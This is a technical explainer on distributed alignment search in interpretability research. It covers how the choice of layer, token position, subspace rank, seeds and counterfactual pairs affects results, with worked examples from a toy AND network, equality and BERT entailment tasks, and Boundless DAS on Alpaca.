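# Choosing layer, token position and subspace dimension when searching for causal subspaces

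## What a search for a causal subspace has to fix in advance

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained neural network carries out. A researcher guesses the algorithm behind some behaviour, picks one of its variables, and searches inside the network for a set of directions that carry the variable's value. The researcher tests these directions causally by copying the values along them from one run of the network into another and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, and it is still in regular use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity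 in LLMs* (2026) applies it to how language models keep track of pronouns.

Gradient descent finds the directions, but the researcher first has to choose where in the network to look, how many directions to allow, and which pairs of inputs to train on. A bad choice can make the search miss a variable that the network does represent, or give a high score to directions that have little to do with the variable.

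### Activations and interchange interventions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of d numbers, which its layers update in turn. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token's running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. Both read from the stream through a linear map and add their results back to it.

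Every component reads from and writes to the residual stream linearly, so the stream has no preferred set of axes. One could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave identically. (Elhage and colleagues set aside a normalisation step here, which complicates the picture slightly.) So there is no reason to expect a variable to line up with a single coordinate. It may well lie along a direction with small components in hundreds of coordinates, which is why DAS searches over rotated directions and not over individual neurons.

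The test is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records an activation, then runs the network on the base and overwrites the same activation with the recorded one. The overwrite happens at a site, which is a layer, a token position and a component (the residual stream, an MLP output or an attention head). Many papers call this operation activation patching, but *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), points out that the name also covers cruder edits such as adding noise or setting values to zero. An interchange intervention has the advantage that each component only takes values the network computes for some input.

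The search compares the network with a high-level model, which is the hypothesised algorithm written as variables with causal links. The same swap in this model sets one variable to its value for the source input and leaves the rest at their base values, which gives a predicted answer. A counterfactual pair consists of a base input, a source input and this predicted answer. The network passes on that pair if the swap inside it produces the predicted answer.

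### The swap, the loss and the score

The simplest interchange intervention swaps the entire activation at a site. It involves no training, and the name for it here is whole-vector patching. DAS swaps only a part:

h′ = h_base + VVᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the two activations, each with d numbers, and V is a matrix with d rows and k columns. The columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and they are perpendicular to one another. Multiplying the difference h_source − h_base by Vᵀ gives its components along the k chosen directions. Multiplying those components by V turns them back into a vector of d numbers, which the formula adds to h_base. The new activation matches the source along the k directions and the base in every direction perpendicular to them. The rank of the swap is k.

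Papers write this operation in several ways. *ReFT* (2024), a fine-tuning paper that borrows it from DAS, uses the same formula with a matrix R in place of Vᵀ. Geiger and colleagues use a full d × d rotation. They rotate both activations, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back. This gives the same result because the first k rotated axes are the columns of V.

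Training leaves the network's own weights frozen and changes only V. For a base b and a source s, let y*(b, s) be the high-level model's prediction, and let p_V(y | b, s) be the probability that the network gives to answer y after the swap. The search minimises the cross-entropy loss over n training pairs:

L(V) = −Σ log p_V( y*(b, s) | b, s )

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network's answer after the swap, ŷ_V(b, s), matches the prediction:

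IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ ŷ_V(b, s) = y*(b, s) ]

where 1[·] equals one if the statement in the brackets is true and zero otherwise. The loss is smooth, so gradient descent can work on it, while IIA only counts hits. In the original definition the sum for IIA runs over every possible combination of inputs. With natural language nobody can do that, and papers average over a sample of pairs. Which sample they take turns out to matter a great deal, even in a network with two neurons.

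### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues explain the method on a network that computes a logical AND. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and has two hidden neurons:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. A positive output counts as true. The outputs for [0,0], [0,1], [1,0] and [1,1] are −1.80, −1.20, −0.52 and +0.08, so the network is right on all four inputs, though only narrowly on [1,1]. The high-level model has two variables, P (the value of the first input) and Q (the value of the second), and outputs "P and Q". The search has to find P in the hidden layer.

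With [0,1] as the base and [1,1] as the source, moving P over from the source gives P = 1, while Q stays at the base's 1, so the predicted answer is true. The obvious place to look for P is neuron 1. Its value for the source is 0.60 and neuron 2 keeps its base value of 0.94, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false, and the swap fails. A researcher who stopped here would conclude that the network doesn't represent P separately from Q.

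That conclusion would be wrong, because neuron 1 holds a mixture. Undoing the rotation separates the two, and the activation's component along the direction v = (0.94, 0.34) is exactly x1. With v as the single column of V, the swap produces h′ = (0.60, 1.28) and an output of +0.08, which counts as true, as predicted.

If the base stays the same and the source changes to [1,0], the prediction is still true, since Q stays at the base's 1. Swapping neuron 1 now gives 0.94 + 0.94 − 1.8 = +0.08, and so does swapping along v. The neuron swap failed before because the second input contributed −0.34 to neuron 1, and a source with x2 = 0 has no such contribution. A researcher who trained or tested only on this pair could not tell the wrong subspace from the right one.

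Swapping both dimensions at once has the opposite pattern. With source [1,1] it gives +0.08 and passes, but only because source and base happen to agree on Q. With source [1,0] it gives −0.52 and fails, because it carries Q = 0 across along with P = 1. The last column of this table extends the count to all sixteen combinations of base and source (simple arithmetic from the weights above):

| Part swapped | Base [0,1], source [1,1] | Base [0,1], source [1,0] | Correct out of 16 |
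|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −0.26, wrong | +0.08, right | 15 |
| Direction v | +0.08, right | +0.08, right | 16 |
| Both dimensions | +0.08, right | −0.52, wrong | 12 |
| Nothing | −1.20, wrong | −1.20, wrong | 12 |

The wrong neuron has an IIA of 94% on the full set. Making no intervention gets 75%, because on most pairs the change in P doesn't affect the answer. An IIA therefore means little without the baseline for the same pairs, and a subspace that mixes up two variables can still score 94%. IIA also depends only on the sign of the output, so directions at any angle between about 14° and 23° get a perfect score on all sixteen pairs, even though only the one at 20° isolates P exactly.

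### What changes when the rank equals the full dimension

DAS at full rank is the same as whole-vector patching, as the row for "both dimensions" shows in the toy example. If k = d, the columns of V span the whole space, so VVᵀ is the identity matrix and the formula becomes h′ = h_source, which leaves nothing to learn.

The two operations therefore support different claims. When whole-vector patching succeeds, the site carries information that changes the output as predicted, but that information may be a different variable, several variables together, or the final answer. For example, patching the whole stream at the last token after the last layer of a language model reproduces the source's next-token prediction, so any algorithm whose predicted answer matches the source's will pass there. A successful low-rank swap supports the stronger claim that the network represents the variable separately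 from the activation's other contents, so that the variable can be changed without changing them. This holds only if the pairs include sources that differ from the base in those other contents.

Researchers often use whole-vector patching, which needs less compute, to choose where to search for a subspace. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) first patches whole vectors to find the token position with the largest causal effect, which is the full stop at the end of the target sentence, and then trains DAS at that position. This is sensible, but it can miss a causal subspace, as the AND network shows. If every pair had been like base [0,1] and source [1,0], whole-vector patching would have failed on all of them, and researchers using it as a filter would have ruled out a layer where P lies in a clean one-dimensional subspace.

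### How much freedom the search has

In the AND network, a search at rank 1 has a single number to find, the angle of v. In a real model it has thousands or millions, and the count is easy to work out. V has dk entries. The requirement that the columns have length one and stand perpendicular to each other removes k(k+1)/2 degrees of freedom. Another k(k−1)/2 make no difference, since turning the k columns among themselves changes V but leaves VVᵀ, and so the swap, exactly as it was. What remains is

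dk − k² = k(d − k)

which is the standard dimension of the set of all k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. Mathematicians call that set the Grassmann manifold, and Bendokat, Zimmermann and Absil (2020), in *A Grassmann Manifold Handbook*, derive the same number from the groups of rotations involved.

For a residual stream with d = 4,096, a common width for models of seven or eight billion parameters, the count is 4,095 at rank 1 and 258,048 at rank 64. It peaks at about 4.2 million at rank 2,048, then falls to zero at full rank. The count is symmetric around the peak because choosing which directions to swap also determines which to leave alone.

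At a fixed rank, a search can train a full rotation or only the columns it needs. This choice affects memory and speed, but the family of possible swaps stays the same. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) trains a full 4,096 × 4,096 rotation, which has 16.8 million entries whatever the rank. The *RAVEL* benchmark (2024) learns only the k columns it needs, because computing the full set takes a lot of computation.

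A search with more free numbers needs more training pairs, because each pair supplies little information. In a task with two possible answers, it is at most one bit, which rules out the subspaces that give the wrong answer. The complete set of sixteen pairs narrowed a single angle to a range of about nine degrees. A few hundred pairs can't be expected to narrow down a quarter of a million numbers in the same way, so many different subspaces of rank 64 may reach a high training score, and some of these will fail on new inputs. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses 10,000 pairs for training and another 1,000 for validation and testing. The multiple-choice task that Mueller and colleagues built for MIB has only 260 instances, so a search at rank 64 in a stream of width 4,096 would have about a thousand free numbers per instance.

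That ratio alone doesn't prove that a search has overfitted, because the frozen network limits what any swap can do to the output, and many of the free directions may hardly affect the loss. Showing that a search hasn't overfitted requires a held-out test on pairs, words or prompt templates not used in training.

### The choices, one by one

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) is a recent example that involves nearly all of these decisions. It searches two checkpoints of a language model for the carry in four-digit arithmetic, using Boundless DAS, a variant by Wu and colleagues that learns the rank along with the rotation. For both checkpoints, the site is layer 7, immediately before the model computes the target column. The two problems in every training pair have different incoming carries but the same preceding output digit, and the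 predicted answer differs from the original in a single digit. The researchers ran three random seeds for the selected site and compared them on a tuning set before freezing the result.

The learned subspaces were large, with 2,137 and 2,102 dimensions. That is just over half of the activation's dimensions, and k(d − k) peaks at exactly half. On held-out problems, the swap produced the exact predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one checkpoint and 12.5% for the other. Scores on the tuning set were similarly poor, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the problem wasn't just a failure to generalise. A failed search doesn't reveal which of its fixed choices was to blame. The carry may sit at another layer or token, be spread over several tokens, or be encoded in a way that no linear subspace captures. The optimiser may also have got stuck.

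**Layer and token position** have to be chosen together. At an early layer the network may not have computed the variable yet, and at a late one it may already have turned the variable into an answer. In between, attention heads copy information from token to token, so a variable that is present at one position in layer 10 may matter only at another position by layer 20. *The Geometry of Metaphor* chooses the token by whole-vector patching and then picks the layer with the highest IIA.

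**Component.** The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have written and not erased, so a search there is the least likely to miss the variable but has the most other information to separate it from. The vector inside a single attention head is far smaller, often 64 or 128 numbers according to Elhage and colleagues. A rank-1 search has 127 free parameters at d = 128, compared with 4,095 in a residual stream of width 4,096. However, one head may hold only part of a variable that several heads supply jointly.

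**Rank.** If the rank k is too small, the subspace can't hold the whole variable. If it is too large, the swap can also carry other variables, as swapping both dimensions did in the AND network. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* notes that standard DAS requires a manual search for a good k. Wu and colleagues observe that a thorough search in a 1,024-dimensional representation would require a separate run for every k from 1 to 1,024, so people try a handful of values instead. Boundless DAS removes the need to choose k in advance, but the other choices remain.

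**Choice and number of pairs.** Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent". In the AND network, for example, source [1,1] rules out the wrong neuron but not the whole-vector swap, and source [1,0] does the reverse, so a training set needs both kinds. It also needs enough of each for the rank in use, and testing requires further pairs. How far the test pairs should differ from the training pairs is a separate decision. In one MIB task, the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name, and the private test set contains names and objects absent from the public training and test sets. A subspace that fitted only the training names would probably do badly on that private set.

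**Random seeds.** Training starts from a random V, and gradient descent can end in a local optimum, where no small change improves the solution but a better one exists elsewhere. Both Geiger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues run three seeds and report the best. This is reasonable because the aim is to learn whether a good subspace exists, and one failed run is weak evidence that it doesn't. But the best score is biased upwards if it is computed on the same pairs used to choose the best run.

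Seeds are the mildest form of that problem, because each further choice multiplies the number of runs. A sweep (the same search repeated over a grid of sites or ranks) that covered 32 layers, ten token positions, five ranks and three seeds would take 4,800 training runs for one variable of one hypothesis. Few groups would run that many, so most sweeps are coarse and can miss the right site. When someone does run thousands of searches, the highest IIA will look impressive partly because it was picked from so many. The remedy, which MIB builds into its data, is to choose the site, rank and seed on a validation set, then report the score on pairs that were not used to make the choice.

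## Equality and word entailment in two small networks: layer and rank

The first sweeps over layer and rank come from the paper that introduced DAS. Geiger and colleagues ran the search on a tiny network that compares pairs of objects and on BERT, an early transformer language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The ranks they found are too dated to reuse in a search on a current model, but the smaller network is simple enough to work out why the search succeeds at one layer and fails at the next.

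### Comparing pairs of objects

In the first task, hierarchical equality, the network receives four objects w, x, y and z. The correct answer is true if both pairs match (w = x and y = z) or if neither does. For example, AABB and ABCD are true, while ABCC and BBCD are false. In the smaller version, each object is a random vector of four numbers, and the network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Each layer ends in a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero), and a linear readout after the last layer outputs true or false. A wider version has 32 neurons per layer. Both versions solve the task perfectly.

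Geiger and colleagues tested three high-level models. "Both equalities" has two variables, one for whether w = x and one for whether y = z, and compares them at the end. "Left equality" has only the first variable and computes everything else in the last step. "First object" has one variable, for the identity of w. All three give the right answer on every input, so only swaps can distinguish them.

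*Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, Geiger's tutorial on the same task, gives an example of such a swap. The base is BBCD and the source is ABCC. Replacing the base's left-equality value with the source's changes it from true to false. The base's right pair doesn't match either, so the predicted answer is true. Both inputs have the answer false on their own, so a swap that changes nothing or carries over the source's final answer would give false and fail on this pair.

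The table gives IIA for DAS on networks with 16 or 32 neurons per layer, and for two baselines. The rank is the number of dimensions for each variable. The training pairs have equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing gets 0.50.

| High-level model and layer | 16 neurons, rank 1 | 16 neurons, rank 2 | 16 neurons, rank 8 | 32 neurons, rank 2 | 32 neurons, rank 4 | 32 neurons, rank 16 | Brute-force search | Localist alignment |
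|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, layer 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Both equalities, layer 2 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Both equalities, layer 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Left equality, layer 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Left equality, layer 2 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
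| Left equality, layer 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| First object, layer 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| First object, layer 2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| First object, layer 3 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Layer matters far more than rank here, and no rank in the table makes up for searching at the wrong layer. For both equalities in the 16-neuron network, raising the rank from 1 to 8 at layer 1 adds 12 points, but moving the rank-8 search to layer 2 loses 43.

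"First object" scores close to chance everywhere in the sweep, but it would score perfectly at the input, one layer before the sweep starts. Replacing the four input numbers for w with the source's four numbers gives the network a new example, for which it produces the correct output.

The last two columns are baselines that swap whole neurons instead of rotated directions. The brute-force search tries windows of adjacent neurons and keeps the best one. The localist alignment replaces the rotation that DAS learned with a nearby matching of directions to single neurons, made by repeatedly taking the largest remaining entry in the rotation matrix. At layer 1, both baselines do much worse than DAS on both equalities, which is good evidence that the network spreads these variables across neurons. The brute-force score isn't the best that whole neurons can do, since the localist alignment beats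 it by 13 points. The search only covers adjacent neurons because trying every possible set would take far too long.

DAS also does worse than brute force in one case, left equality at layer 3, where the search over windows of neurons gets 0.57 and DAS never gets above 0.50. A window of neurons is itself a subspace, so an ideal search at the same rank would do at least as well on the same pairs. Either the two searches used different pairs or gradient descent missed a better subspace, and either way small differences near chance mean little.

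### How a variable drops out between layers

Geiger also builds a network by hand that solves the equality task with objects of two numbers each. Its first layer computes the positive and negative parts of w − x in four neurons, and those of y − z in another four. The first four are all zero exactly when w = x. Swapping their values between two inputs transfers the value of the left equality, and with the matching swap for the right pair this gives an IIA of 1.00 on 2,048 examples.

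The second layer combines the two comparisons. Let p be the total absolute difference between w and x, and q the same for y and z. The layer's four active neurons hold max(p − q, 0), max(q − p, 0), p and q, and the readout computes

score = |p − q| − 0.999999·(p + q)

where a positive score means false. Suppose the base has p = q = 1, so that neither pair matches and the answer is true, and the source has p = 0. Moving the left equality across should make the answer false. But swapping the neuron that holds p gives a score of about −1, which still means true, because the first two neurons were computed from the base's p and have not changed. One could read the left equality off that neuron without error and still be unable to set it there.

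A cleverer choice of direction would not solve this. The readout after the last hidden layer is linear, so, apart from a constant, the decision depends on u·h for some fixed vector u. After a swap along any subspace, with P = VVᵀ, this becomes

u·h′ = u·(I − P)h_base + u·P h_source

which is a number from the base plus a number from the source. Take a base whose right pair matches and one whose right pair doesn't, and call their contributions a₁ and a₀. Take two sources in the same way for the left pair, with contributions b₁ and b₀. If positive means true, the high-level model requires a₁ + b₁ and a₀ + b₀ to be positive, and a₁ + b₀ and a₀ + b₁ to be negative. But the first two sums add up to exactly the same total as the last two, so at least one of the four must come out wrong. (A constant in the readout can go into the a's.) If the four combinations are equally common, no linear swap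 at the last hidden layer can get an IIA above 75%, whatever its rank.

So one could have predicted the failure at layer 3 of the trained network without a search. Its actual score of about 0.50 is lower still, as one would expect if the layer encodes little except the final answer, since the source's answer agrees with the prediction half the time. The argument doesn't cover layer 2, which has another ReLU layer after it, so the low scores there are a finding about these particular networks.

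"Gone" here means that a linear swap can't recover the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a 16-neuron network and also tried a flexible invertible network in place of the rotation. The non-linear version had nearly perfect IIA at every layer for both equalities and for left equality, so the later layers still contain enough information to recover the variables. However, maps this flexible also score well on untrained networks, so their success is weak evidence that the network uses the variables. With a rotation, the paper describes a substantial fall in IIA at the third layer, whereas in the original table nearly all of the fall comes at the second. The layer at which a variable drops out may therefore differ between two networks trained on the same task. The original table doesn't show whether this happens,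 because its three seeds restart the search on the same frozen network.

The hand-built network also suggests why a yes-or-no variable might need eight dimensions. When each object is four numbers, the same design needs eight neurons for the left pair and eight for the right, and the search with the perfect score divides the layer the same way. A single direction captures only one combination of the differences, and two distinct objects can agree on that combination. A trained network may not use this design, but the design would produce a rise from 0.88 at rank 1 to 1.00 at rank 8.

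### Word entailment in BERT

The second experiment uses Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a dataset of sentence pairs in which the two sentences differ by one word. If a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car, so the first sentence entails the second. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. People who are not playing sitars may be playing another instrument, so "not playing sitars" does not entail "not playing instruments". The main high-level model has two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second. As in the equality task, changing either variable flips the answer. The two alternative models have one variable each, which is the entailment between the words in one model and the identity of one word in the other.

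BERT has twelve layers, each representing every token with 768 numbers. Geiger and colleagues searched only at the classification token, a special token at the start of the input, because the final classifier reads its answer from there. Rotating all tokens together would have required about 15.4 billion parameters. The sweep therefore covers layer and rank but not position, so a low score at an early layer may only mean that the variable is still at another token. The table gives IIA at layers 7, 9 and 11.

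| High-level model and layer | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 | Localist alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and entailment, layer 7 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Negation and entailment, layer 9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Negation and entailment, layer 11 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Entailment only, layer 7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Entailment only, layer 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
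| Entailment only, layer 11 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Word identity, layer 7 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Word identity, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Word identity, layer 11 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Layer 9 is the best layer in nearly every case. Entailment alone already gets 0.88 or more at layer 7, while the two-variable model gets about 0.65 there. This gap may be because information about negation reaches the classification token later than information about the words, but checking this would require a sweep over token positions.

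The localist scores are at chance. The paper also gives nine brute-force scores for BERT, but they match the nine in the equality table to two decimal places. Two unrelated networks are very unlikely to produce the same scores by coincidence. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison with brute force on BERT is best ignored.

At layer 11, the two-variable model's score falls from 0.92 to 0.86 when the rank doubles from 128 to 256. Overfitting can't explain this, because the scores are on the training pairs. The larger subspaces may carry over content that should have stayed with the base, since two subspaces of 256 dimensions take up two thirds of the activation. Or the optimiser may have done worse in those runs. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, an independent replication, repeated the search at layer 9 and rank 256 with three seeds and got 0.892, 0.872 and 0.952.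 These training runs differed by up to eight points with layer and rank held fixed, so the six-point fall at layer 11 is weak evidence about the effect of rank.

### Searching inside the subspace

A perfect IIA for entailment does not show what the 256 dimensions contain. They might hold a single yes-or-no value for "the first word entails the second", or they might hold the two words themselves, with later layers computing the relation. Swapping both words together also changes the relation, so the intervention would succeed on every pair in both cases.

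Geiger and colleagues tested for this with a second search. They froze the first rotation and trained another inside the subspace it had found, using half of that subspace's dimensions and a different target. The target was the identity of a word in BERT and the identity of the first object in the equality network. In BERT, the second search reached 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98 inside the entailment subspaces of rank 64, 128 and 256. In the equality network, it stayed at 0.50 or 0.51. They conclude that BERT's "entailment" subspace is really a data structure holding two word identities, while the equality network represents an abstract relation.

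The BERT result is a serious warning because a search for one variable got a perfect score on a subspace that largely holds other variables, even at rank 64, the smallest rank tested. However, the word "identity" may be too strong. In every pair, the replacement word is either broader or narrower than the word it is compared with, and that alone determines the predicted answer. A subspace that encoded how general a word is, but not which word it is, could therefore pass many of these pairs.

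The equality half is weaker than it looks. Searches over all of layer 1 had already failed to find the first object, with scores between 0.49 and 0.52, so a search inside part of that layer had little chance of finding it. The failure also doesn't show that the subspace holds only a truth value. In the hand-built network, the four neurons for the left pair hold the signed difference between w and x. This difference carries much more information than "same" or "different", but it doesn't identify either object, so a second search for the first object's identity isn't designed to detect it.

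At layer 9 of BERT, a search for word identity over all 768 dimensions got an IIA of 0.94 at rank 64 and 0.93 at rank 128. Searches within the entailment subspace got 0.97 and 0.98 at the same ranks. The wider search could have found those subspaces too, so it evidently missed the best one. An IIA of 0.93 can therefore depend on the optimiser as much as on the network.

### Training scores and best seeds

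Both tables give IIA on the pairs used for training, and both keep the best of three seeds. How much this matters depends on how many free numbers the search has for each pair. When it looks for two perpendicular subspaces of rank k at once, the second has to fit into the d − k dimensions that the first leaves over, and the count becomes

k(d − k) + k(d − 2k)

For the equality network at d = 16 and k = 8, the subspace has 64 free parameters. Geiger and colleagues trained on 640,000 pairs, or ten thousand per parameter, which leaves hardly any room to overfit. The rerun by Sutter and colleagues supports this, since they scored held-out pairs over ten seeds and describe the same pattern for linear maps.

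For BERT, with d = 768 and k = 256, there are 196,608 free numbers. The two-variable search had 24,000 training pairs, or about eight free numbers per pair, and the single-variable searches had 10,000 pairs. A training score of 1.00 therefore needs to be checked on held-out pairs. An appendix plots accuracy on unseen pairs during training, using 1,920 test pairs for the two-variable model and 1,000 for the others, but the main table lists only the training scores.

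*Sanity Checks* shuffled the predicted answers and trained the search again. IIA was 0.507, and the training loss stayed almost nine times as high as with the correct answers. A search that could simply memorise its pairs would have fitted the shuffled ones too. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the high score on BERT probably depends on something the network has learned.

Its exact value is less certain. The three seeds in *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* average 0.905, with a best of 0.952, while Geiger and colleagues, who report only their best seed, get 1.00 for the same layer and rank. Someone who runs this search once should expect a score closer to 0.9, and could easily mistake the shortfall for a sign that the layer or rank is wrong.

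## Price comparison in Alpaca: layers, tokens and a learned rank

In BERT, the final classifier reads from a single token, so Geiger and colleagues had an obvious token to search. A model that generates text may hold a variable at any token of its prompt. Wu and colleagues therefore searched across tokens as well as layers when they applied DAS to Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They also learned the rank instead of setting it by hand.

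### Four ways to compare a price

The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes if something costs between two amounts, such as 3.50 and 8.50 dollars, and no otherwise, and then gives a price. All amounts lie between 0.00 and 9.99. The two bounds are between 2.50 and 7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many errors with smaller or larger gaps. With gaps in this range, Alpaca gets 85% of the answers right.

Wu and colleagues tested four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. "Left boundary" has one yes-or-no variable for whether the price is above the lower bound. "Left and right boundary" adds a second for whether the price is below the upper bound. "Mid-point distance" computes the bracket's midpoint and checks whether the price is within half the bracket's length of it. For this model, Wu and colleagues searched only for the midpoint. "Bracket identity" stores both bounds in one variable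 and compares the price with them in the last step.

Suppose the base has a price of 1.50 and bounds of 2.50 and 7.50, while the source has a price of 9.50 and bounds of 3.50 and 8.50. Both answers are no, because the base's price is too low and the source's is too high. But the source's price is above its lower bound and the base's price is below its upper bound, so moving the left-boundary value from source to base should produce a yes. A swap that changes nothing or copies the source's answer fails on this pair because the answer stays no. Moving the bracket would also leave the answer at no, because 1.50 is below 3.50.

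The sweep covered layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 of Alpaca's 32 layers, and every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. It also included the token just before the first digit as a control. In a model like Alpaca, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at the control token can't contain a comparison of the price with the bounds. A high score for a boundary check there would be an artifact of the search.

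This control doesn't work for the other two hypotheses. The bracket and its midpoint depend only on the instruction, which comes before the control token, so the network could well represent them at that token.

### A mask in place of a fixed rank

Ordinary DAS rotates the activation and swaps its first k coordinates. Gradient descent can't adjust k, because k is a whole number and the loss has no slope with respect to it. Boundless DAS gets round this with a mask M, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each of the d rotated coordinates:

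h′ = R⁻¹( (1 − M) ∘ R·h_base + M ∘ R·h_source )

Here R is the full rotation and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. A coordinate with a mask value of 1 takes the source's value, and one with a mask value of 0 keeps the base's. A mask value of 0.3 gives a blend of 30% source and 70% base.

Each variable j gets the coordinates between two boundaries, b_j and b_(j+1), which can be fractional numbers. The mask value for coordinate i is

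M_j(i) = sigmoid( (i − b_j)/β ) · sigmoid( (b_(j+1) − i)/β )

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. The first factor is close to 1 above the lower boundary and the second is close to 1 below the upper boundary, so their product is a plateau with sloping sides. With two variables, the swap uses one mask for each. Restricting a variable to an unbroken run of coordinates costs nothing, because the rotation can put any directions there.

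The number β, called the temperature, sets how gentle the slopes are. Wu and colleagues lower it from 50 to 0.1 during training. For a variable that occupies coordinates 0 to 400, the formula gives these mask values near the upper boundary:

| Coordinate | β = 50 | β = 10 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 350 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 450 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
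| 500 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training can adjust the boundary because the mask starts with a gentle slope. Moving a boundary noticeably changes the mask only within about 5β of it, where β is the temperature. That is 250 coordinates on either side at β = 50 but half a coordinate at β = 0.1. So training has to settle the width while the temperature is still fairly high, and the last steps mostly adjust the rotation. For evaluation, Wu and colleagues set each mask value to 0 or 1, which gives an ordinary DAS swap with a fixed rank.

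To see how the width behaves, they took 100 runs and split them by whether it ended at zero. In the successful runs, each variable ended up with 5 to 10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 205 to 410. IIA rose quickly and then held steady while the subspace shrank. In the failed runs the width went to zero, which means that the search found no directions worth swapping. (The plot of these runs counts half the activation as a width of 1. If the 5 to 10% comes straight from that axis, the true share is half as large.)

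The smaller of these ranks leaves about 800,000 free parameters and the larger leaves 1.5 million, which is 40 to 75 for each of the 20,000 training pairs. A score on the training pairs would therefore mean little, so the paper's test on 1,000 held-out pairs matters.

The paper's objective contains only the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't explain why the width would fall to zero at a site with nothing to find. The explanation is in the released code. *Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023), a tutorial that reproduces the left-boundary result, adds the width to the loss as a fraction of the activation's dimensions. At a useful site, training removes dimensions until removing more would raise the cross-entropy by more than it lowers the width term. If the site has nothing to find, training can reduce only the width term, so the width falls to zero.

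If the paper's runs used the same term, the learned rank is a compromise between accuracy and size, and it doesn't measure how many dimensions a yes-or-no check needs. The figure of 5 to 10% would then depend on the term's weight as well as on Alpaca, and a larger weight would presumably have given a smaller rank.

### Reading the heat map

Wu and colleagues plot IIA as a heat map with one cell for each layer and token. For both boundary hypotheses, scores are high in the earlier layers around the price and in the later layers at the end of the prompt. The prompt has 82 tokens, numbered from 0. At layer 10 the scores peak at token 75, one or two tokens after the price, then drop sharply at tokens 76 to 79. They are high again at the last token. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca finishes the boundary checks at token 75 by about layer 10, then copies the results to the last token, where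 it produces its answer.

A low score on tokens 76 to 79 means that intervening there has little effect on the answer, as one would expect if attention heads copy the result directly from token 75. The information may still be present at those tokens. A search restricted to the last token would have found the boundary checks only in later layers and missed where they first appear.

The colours on the map show rescaled IIA values, where zero is the score of a random rotation and the top of the scale is Alpaca's task accuracy. A value close to zero therefore means an IIA of about 0.5. The layer axis was upside down in the first version of the paper and was later corrected.

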